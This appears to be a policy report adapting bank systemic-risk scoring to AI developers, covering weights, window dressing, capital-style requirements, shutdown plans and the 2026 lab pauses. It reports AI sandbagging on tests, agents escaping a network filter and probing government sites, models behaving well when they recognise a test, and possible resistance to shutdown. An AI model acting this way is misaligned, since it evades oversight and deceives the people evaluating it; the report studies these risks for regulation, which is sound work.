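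Executives at the two objecting banks also thought the change conflicted with the reform's purpose of encouraging lending to the wider economy. The Federal Reserve argues that the present formula gives perverse results because a bank can lower its funding score by adding risk-weighted assets while its funding stays the same. If the score is meant to measure damage, the Federal Reserve has the better argument, since a forced sale of assets financed by $600 billion of funding would hurt other firms more than a sale half that size. The objection about lending raises the separate question of what the surcharge should encourage.

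The dispute is partly about correcting an old mistake. In 2015 the Federal Reserve intended funding to make up 20% of the second score, like the other categories. But it had little data, because banks were still building the systems to report it, and funding made up 30.7% of scores in 2016 and 28.9% in 2024. The first weights for AI developers would also rest on poor data, so a regulator should set a date for revising them before any company comes to depend on the error.

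### When foreign business counts as domestic

Cross-border activity has a weight of 20%, but it made up 30.8% of the scores of large European Union and Swiss banks in Risk.net's analysis *Cross-border risks drive European G-Sib scores*. European banks do much of their business in neighbouring countries, and every loan from France to Italy counts as cross-border.

Banks in the euro area argue that their business in other euro-area countries is partly domestic. They belong to the European banking union, which has a single supervisor for large banks and a common authority for winding them down. These arrangements should make it easier to wind down a failed bank across borders, but losses at a French bank can still hurt Italian borrowers.

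In May 2022 the Basel Committee reached a compromise that kept the official scores but added a parallel set for G-SIBs based in the banking union, which can change their buckets. The parallel score gives a bank 66% of the reduction it would get if business within the union counted as domestic. A bank that scores 240 points officially and would score 210 on that basis gets 66% of the 30-point difference taken off. Its parallel score is about 220, which moves it from bucket 2 to bucket 1. The adjustment can't remove a bank from the list.

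An AI regulator that counted foreign users would face the same question. A French developer with customers in Germany would score for cross-border activity, while a Californian developer with customers in Texas would not. Treating the European Union as one jurisdiction would remove that difference. This would probably be right when measuring the risk that a home government cuts off foreign users, but less appropriate for incidents that each country's authorities have to handle.

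### Choosing weights for AI developers

A regulator could set the weights by asking experts to compare specific changes, such as whether a developer's failure would do more damage if it had another 10% of the sample's critical customers or another 10% of the sample's agents with broad permissions. The answers translate directly into weights, which set how much an increase in one indicator counts relative to an increase in another. This would be better than asking experts to divide 100 points among the categories, because asking how "important" complexity is invites vague answers.

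The regulator must then combine the answers. Suppose five experts give complexity weights of 10%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 45%, and split the rest equally among the other categories. The median weight of 20% puts D ahead of C, but the mean of 25% reverses the order. Experts may also have worked for one of the developers, or hope to work for one. The regulator should therefore choose the experts and the rule for combining their answers before anyone knows the developers' figures.

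Alternatively, the regulator could use stress scenarios, describing particular failures and estimating how much damage each would do. For example, it could assume that the damage from a long outage depends equally on interconnectedness and substitutability, and that the damage from agents that escape control depends only on complexity.

| Scenario | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage | 27.5 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
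| Agents escape control | 20.0 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| Average of the two | 23.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 11.3 |

C ranks last in the outage scenario, first in the scenario where agents escape, and second on average. The regulator still has to decide how much each scenario counts, but people can debate that using evidence, such as past outages, more easily than they can debate an abstract weight for complexity. The scenarios also show which harms the score leaves out, such as the theft of a model.

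Bank researchers can also check official scores against measures of systemic risk based on the prices of banks' shares and other securities. Such measures would be less useful for AI developers, because a developer's share price reflects what investors expect to lose, and most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

A regulator can try every set of weights within reasonable limits, rather than choosing one, and report how much each developer's score and rank change. In the table below, each category's weight varies from 10% to 30%, and the five weights always add up to 100%.

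| Developer | Lowest score | Highest score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.0 | 39.0 | 1–2 |
| B | 31.0 | 41.0 | 1–2 |
| C | 9.5 | 18.5 | 3–4 |
| D | 12.5 | 19.5 | 3–4 |

We can't tell from these figures whether A or B matters more, but both are clearly ahead of C and D. A has a higher share than D in every category, so no set of weights could put D ahead of A. If the other categories split the remaining weight equally, C would overtake A only if complexity counted for more than about 56% of the score.

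A range would also make lobbying less rewarding. If B persuaded the regulator to lower the weight of substitutability slightly, its exact score would fall, but it would still rank in the top two. Companies would probably lobby over the limits of the range instead, because wide limits make it easier to argue that a result is uncertain.

### Small differences and steep steps

Weights matter most to firms close to a cutoff. In the scores based on end-2014 data, the Nordic bank Nordea scored exactly 130, the cutoff for G-SIBs, while Royal Bank of Canada scored 123 and stayed off the list. A slightly different formula could have reversed their positions.

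A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold another €5 billion of equity if its score rises from 129 points to the cutoff of 130. If the surcharge instead rose evenly by half a percentage point for every 100 points, each point above the cutoff would add €25 million to this bank's required equity. The Federal Reserve's proposed steps of 0.1 percentage points would come closer to an even rise. Neither change would remove the jump at the cutoff unless the surcharge started from zero there.

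If an AI regulator set its cutoff at 15% of the sample, equal weights would put D on the list and leave C off. Doubling the weight for complexity would swap them. C would then gain a set of legal duties and D would lose them, even though neither company's models or customers had changed.

The regulator could avoid this by using the range of scores. A and B score above 15% under every set of weights in the table, so they would go on the list automatically. C and D could fall on either side of that line, so the regulator would examine each one and document its reasons, as bank supervisors must when they override a score. For C, officials would look at what its agents can do and how quickly its staff could stop them.

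## Has scoring made banks safer, or only better at managing their scores?

A bank just above a bucket boundary can lower its score by permanently cutting business that would hurt others if the bank failed. It can also cut that business for a few days around the date when regulators measure it, then restore it. Researchers have found signs of both, but the evidence for temporary cuts is much stronger.

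### More capital, much the same structure

The FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) covers the surcharges, TLAC, closer supervision and new ways of winding banks down, so it can't isolate the effect of the score. It concludes that the reforms made large banks more resilient and brought society net benefits.

The FSB's consultation draft, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), compares G-SIBs with banks that matter mainly to their own countries and with ordinary banks. In 2011, Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses while a bank is still operating, was about 12% of risk-weighted assets in every group. By 2018 it had reached about 16% at G-SIBs and domestically important banks and had risen less at ordinary banks, but most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. G-SIBs also still had the least capital relative to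 total assets, at 6%, while every other group averaged more than 7%.

Estimates of default risk point the same way. Based on market prices, the average G-SIB's estimated chance of default fell from 0.9% before the reforms to 0.6% after them, while the figure for other banks stayed at about 0.9%. Again, the difference was not statistically significant.

The market value of large banks' shares, relative to their assets, has barely changed in advanced economies since the reforms. Critics could take this as a sign that the banks are no safer, but the FSB suggests that investors who expect less government support also expect lower profits, and so pay less for the shares.

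The extra capital doesn't seem to have reduced lending. Loans made up a similar share of G-SIBs' assets before and after the reforms, and their volume of syndicated loans (large loans that several banks make together) moved in line with other banks'. But G-SIBs did become more cautious. After 2012 the average credit rating of their syndicated borrowers stabilised while the ratings of other banks' borrowers kept falling, a statistically significant difference.

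There is less evidence that G-SIBs' systemic importance fell. The average G-SIB still had 1,203 subsidiaries in 44 jurisdictions. Its share of its home market fell, mostly between 2012 and 2015, but domestically important banks lost more, even though the global score doesn't set their surcharges. The FSB found that the reforms hadn't changed the pattern of a few very large banks alongside many smaller ones. The FSB (2021) also notes that lending risks may have shifted to non-bank finance.

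Large banks' importance still let them borrow more cheaply than others, apparently because lenders still thought a rescue was possible. This advantage had shrunk since 2012 but was at least as large as before the financial crisis. The pre-crisis figures may be unreliable, though, because markets were underpricing risk at the time.

It is hard to say how much of any change the reforms caused, because the years before them include the crisis itself, other bank rules changed at the same time, and interest rates were unusually low. *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (Hellwig, 2021) argues that the evaluation takes too narrow a view of equity. Besides making bankruptcy less likely, ample equity lets a bank sell fewer assets after a loss, which protects other firms. On this view, the surcharge also limits the damage a troubled bank does before it fails.

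Historical evidence supports the emphasis on capital. Better Markets cites a 2026 working paper by Correia, Luck and Verner on 160 years of American bank failures. They found that failing banks nearly always had weak capital, poor profits or expensive funding beforehand, and that runs did not bring down visibly stronger banks. The surcharge has therefore probably made G-SIBs safer by requiring more equity. It is much less certain that the score has led them to become less dangerous to others.

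### Shrinking for the reporting date

Before regulators added the trading volume indicator, 10 of the 12 indicators were year-end balances, which made up nearly 87% of the score. A bank could therefore lower the indicators behind most of its score by shrinking its measured activity around the reporting date, a practice called window dressing.

*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) looks for window dressing in quarterly data on 166 banks in the European Union from late 2014 to early 2020. It compares each bank's official year-end score with estimates of its score in the third quarter and the following first quarter. The average bank's score fell by about 5 points at year-end. Large banks that report their indicators publicly lost another 4 points, and G-SIBs lost a further 12, for a total of about 20. A few lost more than 70.

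Without these dips, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year. Ten would have been in a higher bucket and three would have joined the G-SIB list. The dips saved the 13 banks an estimated €31 billion of equity a year.

The evidence is stronger for the bucket changes than for the three banks that stayed off the list. Several G-SIBs dipped below a boundary and rebounded year after year. Only one of the three banks clearly did both, and the other two may simply have been growing or shrinking. The results also depend on what banks outside the EU did, because scores are relative. Assuming that the sample totals fell by 15% at every year-end, and also using estimated scores for the year-end itself, would cut the number of affected banks from 13 to five.

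However, the method probably misses some window dressing because it compares year-end with other quarter-ends, when banks also cut back to meet other rules.

G-SIBs mainly reduced their derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms. A 2021 study by Berry and colleagues, as summarised by Garcia and colleagues, found that American G-SIBs mostly cut derivatives, and cut them more after the G-SIB rules were introduced.

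Changing one indicator doesn't move a score very far. If Société Générale had cut its derivatives by 10% at the end of 2024, its overall score would have fallen by less than two points. To cross a boundary, a bank needs to cut several kinds of business at once or already be very close to it.

### Are the G-SIB rules to blame?

Banks have other reasons to look smaller in December. Some taxes and contributions to rescue funds depend on year-end balances, and customers do less business over the holidays. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tried to separate these causes. The three work at the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the European Central Bank, and they used confidential data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They measured each dip as follows:

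window dressing (%) = 100 × [(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] ÷ [½ × (Q3 + Q1)]

Q3 and Q4 are the bank's activity at the end of the third and fourth quarters, and Q1 is its activity a quarter later. The formula adds the fall to the rebound, so a bank whose activity goes from 100 to 80 and back to 100 gets 40%.

The researchers then compared banks close to a bucket boundary with banks further away, before and after the surcharge took effect in 2016. Taxes and holidays affect both groups, but only banks near a boundary can easily save capital by dipping. If dips grew from 5% to 15% at banks near a boundary and from 5% to 8% at the others, the shared causes would explain 3 percentage points of the first group's increase, and the G-SIB rules would explain the other 7.

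In the data, the G-SIB rules explained about half of the year-end fall in derivatives. That half had a face value of roughly €30 trillion, about 5% of the world market, although the money at risk in these contracts is far smaller. The size of the effect is surprising because derivatives make up only one-fifteenth of the score.

The link was weaker for repos, which are short-term loans against securities. Naylor and colleagues also describe a study by Bassi and colleagues, which used daily data and found that European banks' repo volumes fell by about 12.5% at quarter-ends and 25% at year-end. In the last four days of the year, three G-SIBs near a boundary cut the repos that count towards the score but kept those that don't, while three further from a boundary kept both. This is what deliberate window dressing would look like, but six banks is a very small sample.

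These dips can also do harm. Clients find it harder to trade at year-end, prices move more sharply, and any shock then hits a thinner market. Banks that can't easily shrink for a few days, such as those that mostly take deposits and make loans, end up with scores that are too high relative to their rivals'.

### Averaging over the year

The obvious remedy is to measure banks more often. Suppose a bank has 100 units of activity on most days but cuts it to 60 for the last five days of a period.

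| How regulators measure activity | Dips only at year-end | Dips at every quarter-end | Dips at every month-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 97 | 87 | 60 |
| Daily average | 99 | 98 | 93 |

Only daily averaging makes window dressing nearly useless, because the bank has to give up real business for as long as it wants the lower figure. Past experience suggests that averaging works. American banks largely stopped window dressing their capital ratios after regulators switched to quarterly averages, according to research by Allen and Saunders that Garcia and colleagues cite. More recently, European banks that could calculate their leverage ratio from quarter-end balances withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end much more than banks in countries that required daily averages.

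The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018 and began consulting on changes to the G-SIB score in March 2024. According to a commentator in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the committee asked about averaging month-end, quarter-end or daily figures, and preferred daily averages. For the end-2025 exercise, such averages were still only confidential supplementary data.

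The US Federal Reserve's March proposal would also replace some single-date figures with yearly averages. Better Markets, which opposes much of the proposal, wants the Fed to finalise this part immediately and make it stricter. The main drawback is that banks would have to collect and check more data.

The Federal Reserve's plan for smaller steps in the surcharge would help less than it seems. With 100-point buckets, a 20-point dip in score saves about one bank in five half a percentage point of capital, assuming that scores are evenly spread, and saves the rest nothing. If each 20-point step were worth 0.1 percentage points, the same dip would save every bank that amount, so the average reward would be the same. Smaller steps would weaken the temptation for banks right next to a boundary, where researchers found the sharpest dips, but most of the deterrent would have to come from averaging.

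### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Signature Bank of New York failed two days later. The American government feared runs on other banks, so it used a "systemic risk exception", an emergency power that let it protect even deposits above the insured limit.

Silicon Valley Bank was far below the G-SIB cutoff. It had about $209 billion of assets, and a bank with €200 billion of exposures would have scored 19 points for size at the end of 2023. It didn't have to calculate a score, because American banks of its type generally have to do so only once they reach $250 billion of assets.

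The score probably measured the bank's tiny share of the world's banking correctly. But depositors at similar banks could see that their own banks also had large uninsured deposits and bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. Fear can spread between similar banks even when they owe each other nothing, and the score doesn't measure such similarities.

The rescue doesn't prove that the bank's failure would have been systemic, because officials had a weekend to decide and would have been blamed for any panic. Still, if governments will rescue a bank this size, the moral hazard that the G-SIB rules are supposed to reduce extends well beyond the banks on the list.

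Being on the list would probably not have saved the bank. A 1% surcharge would have required about $1 billion of extra equity, while the bank had roughly $15 billion of bond losses that accounting rules let it leave out of its profits and capital. Preventing the failure was the role of supervision and of the rules on interest-rate risk and liquidity.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was in the lowest bucket of the November 2022 G-SIB list. After years of losses and scandals, its clients withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of that year. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities pushed through its sale to UBS for 3 billion francs, supported by central bank loans and a government guarantee. They had a plan for winding the bank down but chose not to use it.

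The score had correctly identified Credit Suisse as a bank whose failure could hurt other countries. Credit Suisse's low bucket was not meant to show how likely it was to fail. A bank's score and its chance of failure can move in opposite directions. If frightened clients take away a fifth of a bank's business, its score also falls by about a fifth, even though the bank is now more likely to fail.

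The bucket also understated what was at stake for Switzerland, where Credit Suisse was the second-largest bank. National rules have to fill that gap.

The sale of Credit Suisse to UBS raises harder questions about the rules for winding banks down. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements when it collapsed, so the surcharge did not protect it from a loss of confidence. Two years earlier, the FSB had warned that its evidence on the new procedures was indirect because so few banks had gone through them. In 2023 the authorities could have used the procedures on Credit Suisse, but they chose a merger instead. The merger also made UBS more systemically important. Both banks were in bucket 1 in 2022, and the combined bank is now in bucket 2.

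### How an AI developer could lower its score

Most window dressing by banks involved no false reporting, because the banks did have fewer derivatives on 31 December. An AI developer could likewise lower many of the candidate indicators through real, legal changes that would not affect the damage its failure would do.

| Indicator | How to lower it without lowering the risk | What would expose it |
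|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Let a cloud partner sell the model and report the usage | Counting all usage of a model for its developer |
| Computing power | Use chips that a partner rents on the developer's behalf | The data centre's records of who ran what |
| Firms that use the models for important work | Describe those uses as trials | Reports from the customers or their regulators |
| Excess downtime of critical customers | Assume that switching is quick | Practice switches |
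| Agents' time between human checks | Have staff approve actions without reading them | Logs of how long each approval took |
| Dangerous capability | Train the model to do badly on known tests | New tests, by outsiders who can retrain the model |

A developer could also avoid the cutoff by splitting in two. If the cutoff is 15% of the sample and a developer has 24%, two companies with 12% each would both fall below it. The bank score prevents the simplest version of this by covering whole groups, but a developer could still hand half its business to a company it doesn't own, under an exclusive licence. If both companies run the same model, one flaw could stop them both, so the scorer should add their usage together.

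Timing matters more for AI developers than for banks. A developer that expects a new model to push it over the cutoff could launch on 2 January instead of 30 December and gain most of a year. Averaging alone makes this worse, since it also dilutes sudden rises. A scorer could use either the latest quarter or the average of the last four, whichever is higher:

| Share of the sample in four quarters | Average | Latest quarter | Figure used |
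|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 20 (a dip) | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 20, 20, 20, 60 (a launch) | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Each quarterly figure should itself be a daily average, or developers would start dipping at quarter-ends.

The hardest indicators to fake are those that someone else records for their own reasons. An electricity company bills a data centre for the power it uses, and a chip manufacturer knows how many chips it delivered. Customers with no stake in a developer's score know whether they could manage without that developer. A developer can move these quantities to a partner but can't easily make them disappear.

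Agents' permissions are also a good indicator, because the easiest way for a developer to lower its score is to remove an agent's right to change important systems, which makes the agent less dangerous. The developer might restore the permissions after the reporting date, but a log of permissions over the whole year would show the change.

Test results are probably the easiest to manipulate. A developer can train a model to avoid certain answers while leaving the underlying knowledge in place, and some models can underperform on tests without such training. A poor result may therefore mean that the model is harmless, or only that the test failed to reveal what it can do.

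### Do Mehta's countermeasures work?

Mehta calls gaming the "most structurally important failure mode" of his proposal and borrows several remedies from bank regulation. The first is a limit on how far a developer's own estimates can depart from standard ones. Banks may use internal models to calculate their risk-weighted assets, and some chose assumptions that made the results look small. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's figure can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If a bank's model produces €60 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

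For AI developers, he would publish tables that any trained evaluator could use to rate a model's autonomy and reach. These tables, together with his rule that developers disclose both their own result and the standard one, should stop developers from simply picking flattering ratings. But a developer can still design its systems around the tables. If agents that need human approval get a lower autonomy rating, a developer can add an approval button that staff press hundreds of times a day. And if a developer reports false facts about a model, both results will be wrong and may still agree.

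Outside audits would catch false information but do little about window dressing, because an auditor who checked a bank's derivatives on 31 December would find the reported figure correct. Mehta's trailing measures would deal better with temporary changes, for the same reason that averaging works for banks.

Mehta would also discourage developers from avoiding testing, by placing stricter controls on models with few weighted hours of expert testing. In his illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, an hour with permission to retrain it as 0.7, and an hour of ordinary use as 0.2. A thousand hours of ordinary use by independent testers would therefore count as only 200. This is a sensible way to discourage superficial testing, but it gives developers a reason to pay for many hours of repetitive work. Mehta recognizes this and suggests giving less weight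 to hours that repeat earlier testing.

His claim that moving thresholds are harder to game is less convincing. The amount of business it takes to reach a G-SIB boundary already changes every year, and banks window dress anyway. Naylor and colleagues found that those near a boundary seemed to aim well below it, presumably to allow for the uncertainty. A moving threshold means a bank has to cut more business to be safely below it, but it doesn't prevent gaming.

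In the same data, banks that expected to land just above a boundary did less window dressing than those just below it, perhaps because they expected supervisors to use their judgment and move them back up if they dipped below it. If so, an AI regulator could discourage temporary changes by announcing that it will ignore them, provided that developers believe it will check. Mehta doesn't include this deterrent among his remedies for gaming.

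## What should a high score require of an AI developer?

Banks work to lower their scores because a high score is expensive. A high-scoring bank must meet a capital surcharge and a total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) requirement, and must prepare a living will. These requirements serve different purposes, so a regulator who adapted the scheme to AI developers would have to find a counterpart for each.

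### What the bank requirements do

The surcharge makes failure less likely and, because equity usually costs more than debt, gives the bank a reason to shrink.

If a bank fails anyway, authorities can use its TLAC, a required minimum of equity and long-term debt, to cover losses and rebuild its capital. Investors then pay for the rescue (a "bail-in") instead of taxpayers (a "bailout"). Since January 2022, the FSB (2015) standard has required G-SIBs to hold TLAC of at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets and 6.75% of their total exposures. G-SIBs from emerging economies have until 2028.

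Suppose a bank has €1,000 billion of exposures, all of them assets on its balance sheet, and €500 billion of risk-weighted assets. The first test requires €90 billion of TLAC and the second €67.5 billion, so the bank needs €90 billion. It has €110 billion, made up of €50 billion of equity and €60 billion of long-term debt. Then it loses €70 billion:

| € billion | Before | After the loss | After the write-down |
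|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 930 | 930 |
| Deposits and other protected debts | 890 | 890 | 890 |
| Long-term debt | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Equity | 50 | −20 | 40 |

The authorities cancel €20 billion of the long-term debt to cover the shortfall and convert the other €40 billion into new shares. The old shareholders lose everything, and depositors lose nothing. The debt holders, who were owed €60 billion, now own a bank with €40 billion of equity.

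This works only if the debt is still there when the bank fails. The FSB (2015) therefore excludes debt that holders can call in at short notice, since they would do so at the first sign of trouble. BIS's *TLAC* (2017) explains that the debt must also rank below deposits so that authorities can impose losses on investors first.

The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) describes how this might happen in Britain. The Bank would like three months to prepare. It would then take over the process during a single weekend, imposing losses in the same order as an ordinary insolvency. No creditor should end up worse off than in an insolvency. Britain introduced this power in 2013, but the Bank had never used it when it published the guide in April 2026, and few authorities elsewhere have used theirs.

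The FSB estimated in 2015 that TLAC would cost 2–2.8 basis points of GDP a year and bring annual benefits of at least 15 basis points. The benefits come from rarer and milder crises, so they depend on authorities being willing to use the write-down. The Swiss authorities could have used it with Credit Suisse but chose a merger instead.

A living will sets out how a bank could fail in an orderly way. American banks' plans are confidential except for a public section, according to the FDIC (2025), which insures American bank deposits. In May 2026 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve found no shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest American banks (FDIC, *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters*, 2026). They had faulted at least one bank in every earlier round, according to Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*. The plans may have improved, since banks now practise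 selling assets quickly and drawing on backup funding. But supervisors also have fewer resources and may be examining the plans less closely.

Jonathan Gould, who supervises US national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, questioned the value of the plans in January 2026, according to Patomak Global Partners' *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*. In June the FDIC proposed dropping more than half the required content of a separate set of plans for large insured banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). But Patomak, a consultancy, argues that planning has led banks to simplify their legal structures and improve their data, which helps them even if they never fail.

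### Precautions that rise with the score

Mehta proposes "safety buffers" as a counterpart to bank capital. A developer with riskier models would have to spend more money and time on safety and undergo more independent audits. It might also have to isolate its networks, restrict the tools its agents can use or deploy models more slowly.

More testing helps only if the developer must fix what the testers find. The Federal Reserve can roughly estimate how much extra capital lowers a bank's chance of failure, but nobody can yet do the same for extra hours of testing an AI system.

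ARI distinguishes between auditing whether a developer follows its own safety framework and judging whether that framework is good enough. It would eventually let accredited private firms help with the audits, but the government would always judge the frameworks. The distinction is sensible, because a developer could get a perfect audit by promising very little.

Slower deployment limits the damage from a flaw that testers miss. If only 5% of customers get a new model in its first month, a flaw that appears in that month can affect only those customers. To deal with cases like the Hugging Face breach, the regulator would have to limit internal use in the same way.

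Stronger security reduces the chance of theft, but the overall score is a poor guide to how much security a developer needs. Alder, the invented laboratory with a powerful model and few customers, scores low but needs excellent security. A bank regulator can require extra equity from every G-SIB because equity absorbs losses of any kind. An AI regulator would do better to use the overall score to decide how closely to examine a developer, and the individual categories to choose the remedies. A high score for substitutability would call for backup arrangements for customers, and a high score for complexity would call for more human checks on agents. Security requirements would depend on the developer's most capable model, regardless of the developer's score.

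These precautions give a developer little reason to reduce its systemic importance, because many of them cost about the same whether it has a thousand business customers or a million. A fee that rose with the score would work more like the surcharge on banks. ARI already wants developers to pay for private examinations through a fund run by the regulator, which could set each developer's payment according to its bucket.

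### Money for people outside the company

The debt holders in a bail-in have lent the bank money and earned interest for the risk. Many victims of an AI accident would have no contract with the developer. An AI counterpart to TLAC would therefore have to make sure the developer could compensate these victims.

A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $50 million a year. They would refuse to spend $100 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger, even though it would prevent twice that much expected harm.

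*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups and leave victims only partly compensated. The paper put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. The largest developers are worth far more now, so they could probably survive a claim of that size, but smaller ones still might not. Much of a developer's value is also intangible, and the accident that created the liability could wipe it out.

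The regulator could require one of several kinds of cover:

| Kind of cover | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insurer has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for bad practices | Insurers have little data on rare disasters and will cap what they pay |
| Cash reserve in a separate trust | The money is there even if the developer goes bankrupt | It ties up money that the developer could spend on safety |
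| Bonds that investors lose after an accident | Investors have a reason to watch the developer | Lawyers must define in advance which accidents count |

A TLAC-type bond wouldn't be enough to compensate victims. Cancelling the bond reduces the developer's debt, but it doesn't produce cash for victims if the developer has already spent the loan on chips. The developer would have to put the proceeds in a trust. Banks have a milder version of this problem, because a write-down restores their capital without bringing in cash. The FSB (2026) is still helping authorities work out how to fund a bank during resolution.

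Insurance has another weakness if several developers share a flaw. An insurer that covers five developers for $1 billion each may expect to pay one claim at a time. If the same attack works on all five models, the insurer owes $5 billion at once. The regulator would therefore have to check that the insurer could pay all the claims together, since that is the case the score is meant to address.

### Plans to stop a model or keep it running

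A living will for an AI developer must cover both bankruptcy and the discovery that a model is dangerous. If the developer goes bankrupt, its models may still work, and customers will need someone to keep them running. If a model turns out to be dangerous, someone has to switch it off, even if the company is profitable.

A plan to halt a model should name the people who can order the halt, the events that trigger it and the systems that must stop first. Mehta expects writing such plans to reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. A developer might discover, for example, that its security monitoring runs on the model the plan would halt.

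*Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published rules already tell its models never to resist being shut down. A shutdown plan shouldn't depend on a faulty model following that rule. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests running large training jobs in specific data centres and giving the developer a direct line to their operators, who could physically shut down the hardware if the developer asked.

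China has a similar approach to emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how TC260, a Chinese standards committee, adapted to AI a four-stage system for natural disasters and public health incidents. The paper suggests adding tests for dangerous capabilities and preparing thresholds and precautions in advance, so that officials don't have to invent a response after a model fails a test.

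A regulator could borrow the idea of a bridge bank to keep a developer's customers served after a bankruptcy. The Bank of England can move a failing bank's business to a buyer or to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it owns. A cloud company that already hosts a developer's model could keep running it for critical customers while they switch. If a developer spent $2 billion a year on running its models and critical customers accounted for 5% of that, six months of service for them would cost about $50 million, which the developer could place in a trust beforehand.

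If the model itself is the problem, the bridge would have to offer an older model instead. The developer would need to keep one ready, and its critical customers would need to test it regularly.

Bankruptcy also puts the model's weights at risk. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that it may be hard to tell what a bankrupt AI company owns, because its systems can combine its own code with licensed data, outside infrastructure and service commitments. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that a bankrupt company often controls the changes it made to a model, but that ownership of the underlying pre-trained system is a separate question.

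A bankruptcy sale is normally meant to raise money for creditors, and the highest bidder may not be the best at guarding the weights. Weights are also easy to copy, so a bidder who received them for inspection could keep a copy after losing the auction. The plan could let bidders test the model without receiving the weights, limit the sale to buyers who meet a security standard, and set aside money to pay security staff during the proceedings. It should also cover bonuses to retain the engineers who know how to run the model safely, since they would have other job offers within days.

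### The pauses of 2026

Frontier developers stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, which shows that a halt is feasible. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

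On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said the same month that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

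The companies deserve credit for pausing without a regulator having to order it. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition outsiders had no way to check.

A plan made in advance could have specified the trigger. If OpenAI had committed to stop similar runs whenever an agent reached an outside system without permission, the Hugging Face breach would have activated the plan in July, as soon as the company traced it to its own agents. The September incident would have met the same condition, even though nobody would have thought to list that trick. Such a broad trigger would also stop work over harmless mistakes, so the plan would need a quick way to clear them.

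The plan could also have set a test for restarting, such as requiring OpenAI to repeat the conditions of an escape 1,000 times while outsiders watched. If the agent never escaped, and the trials were independent, the observers could be about 95% confident that its escape rate in those conditions was below 0.3%. They would still know little about how it would behave in other conditions, or whether it had behaved well because it recognised the test.

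Voluntary promises to pause are easy to withdraw. Anthropic committed in its early safety policies to stopping under certain conditions, but in February 2026 it replaced these commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. Mehta thinks the change makes a formal counterpart to banks' living wills more necessary. A rule that applied to every developer in the same bucket would also weaken the argument that a developer should continue because a rival might, but only for rivals that the regulator can reach.

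*Who Can Say No?* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. This access would let evaluators tell whether a pause was real, but it wouldn't by itself let them start or end one. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. Yet Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing before release, the government's evaluator couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests overran a deadline.

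ARI would require every developer's safety framework to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. Senior officials could also order an emergency halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A June order kept Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. Under ARI's rule, the government would have had to present its evidence to a judge within three days.

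### One bucket higher

A bank that moves up a bucket mainly has to hold more equity, but the move would be more complicated for an AI developer. Suppose a regulator has buckets 300 points wide, starting at 500, and Cedar, the invented start-up with thousands of business customers, has 760 points. Many hospitals then adopt its model and would need months to replace it. Cedar's substitutability score rises from 1,000 to 1,500, which raises its overall score to 860 and moves it into the second bucket.

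The requirements and costs below are invented. They assume that Cedar releases four major models a year, that expert testers have full access and charge $500 an hour, and that insurers charge 2% of the amount they cover. Each new model brings in $10 million a week once all customers have it.

| Requirement | First bucket | Second bucket | Who checks | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing of each major model | 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours | Government examiners | $2 million |
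| Independent audits | One a year | Two a year | The regulator, which accredits the auditors | $3 million |
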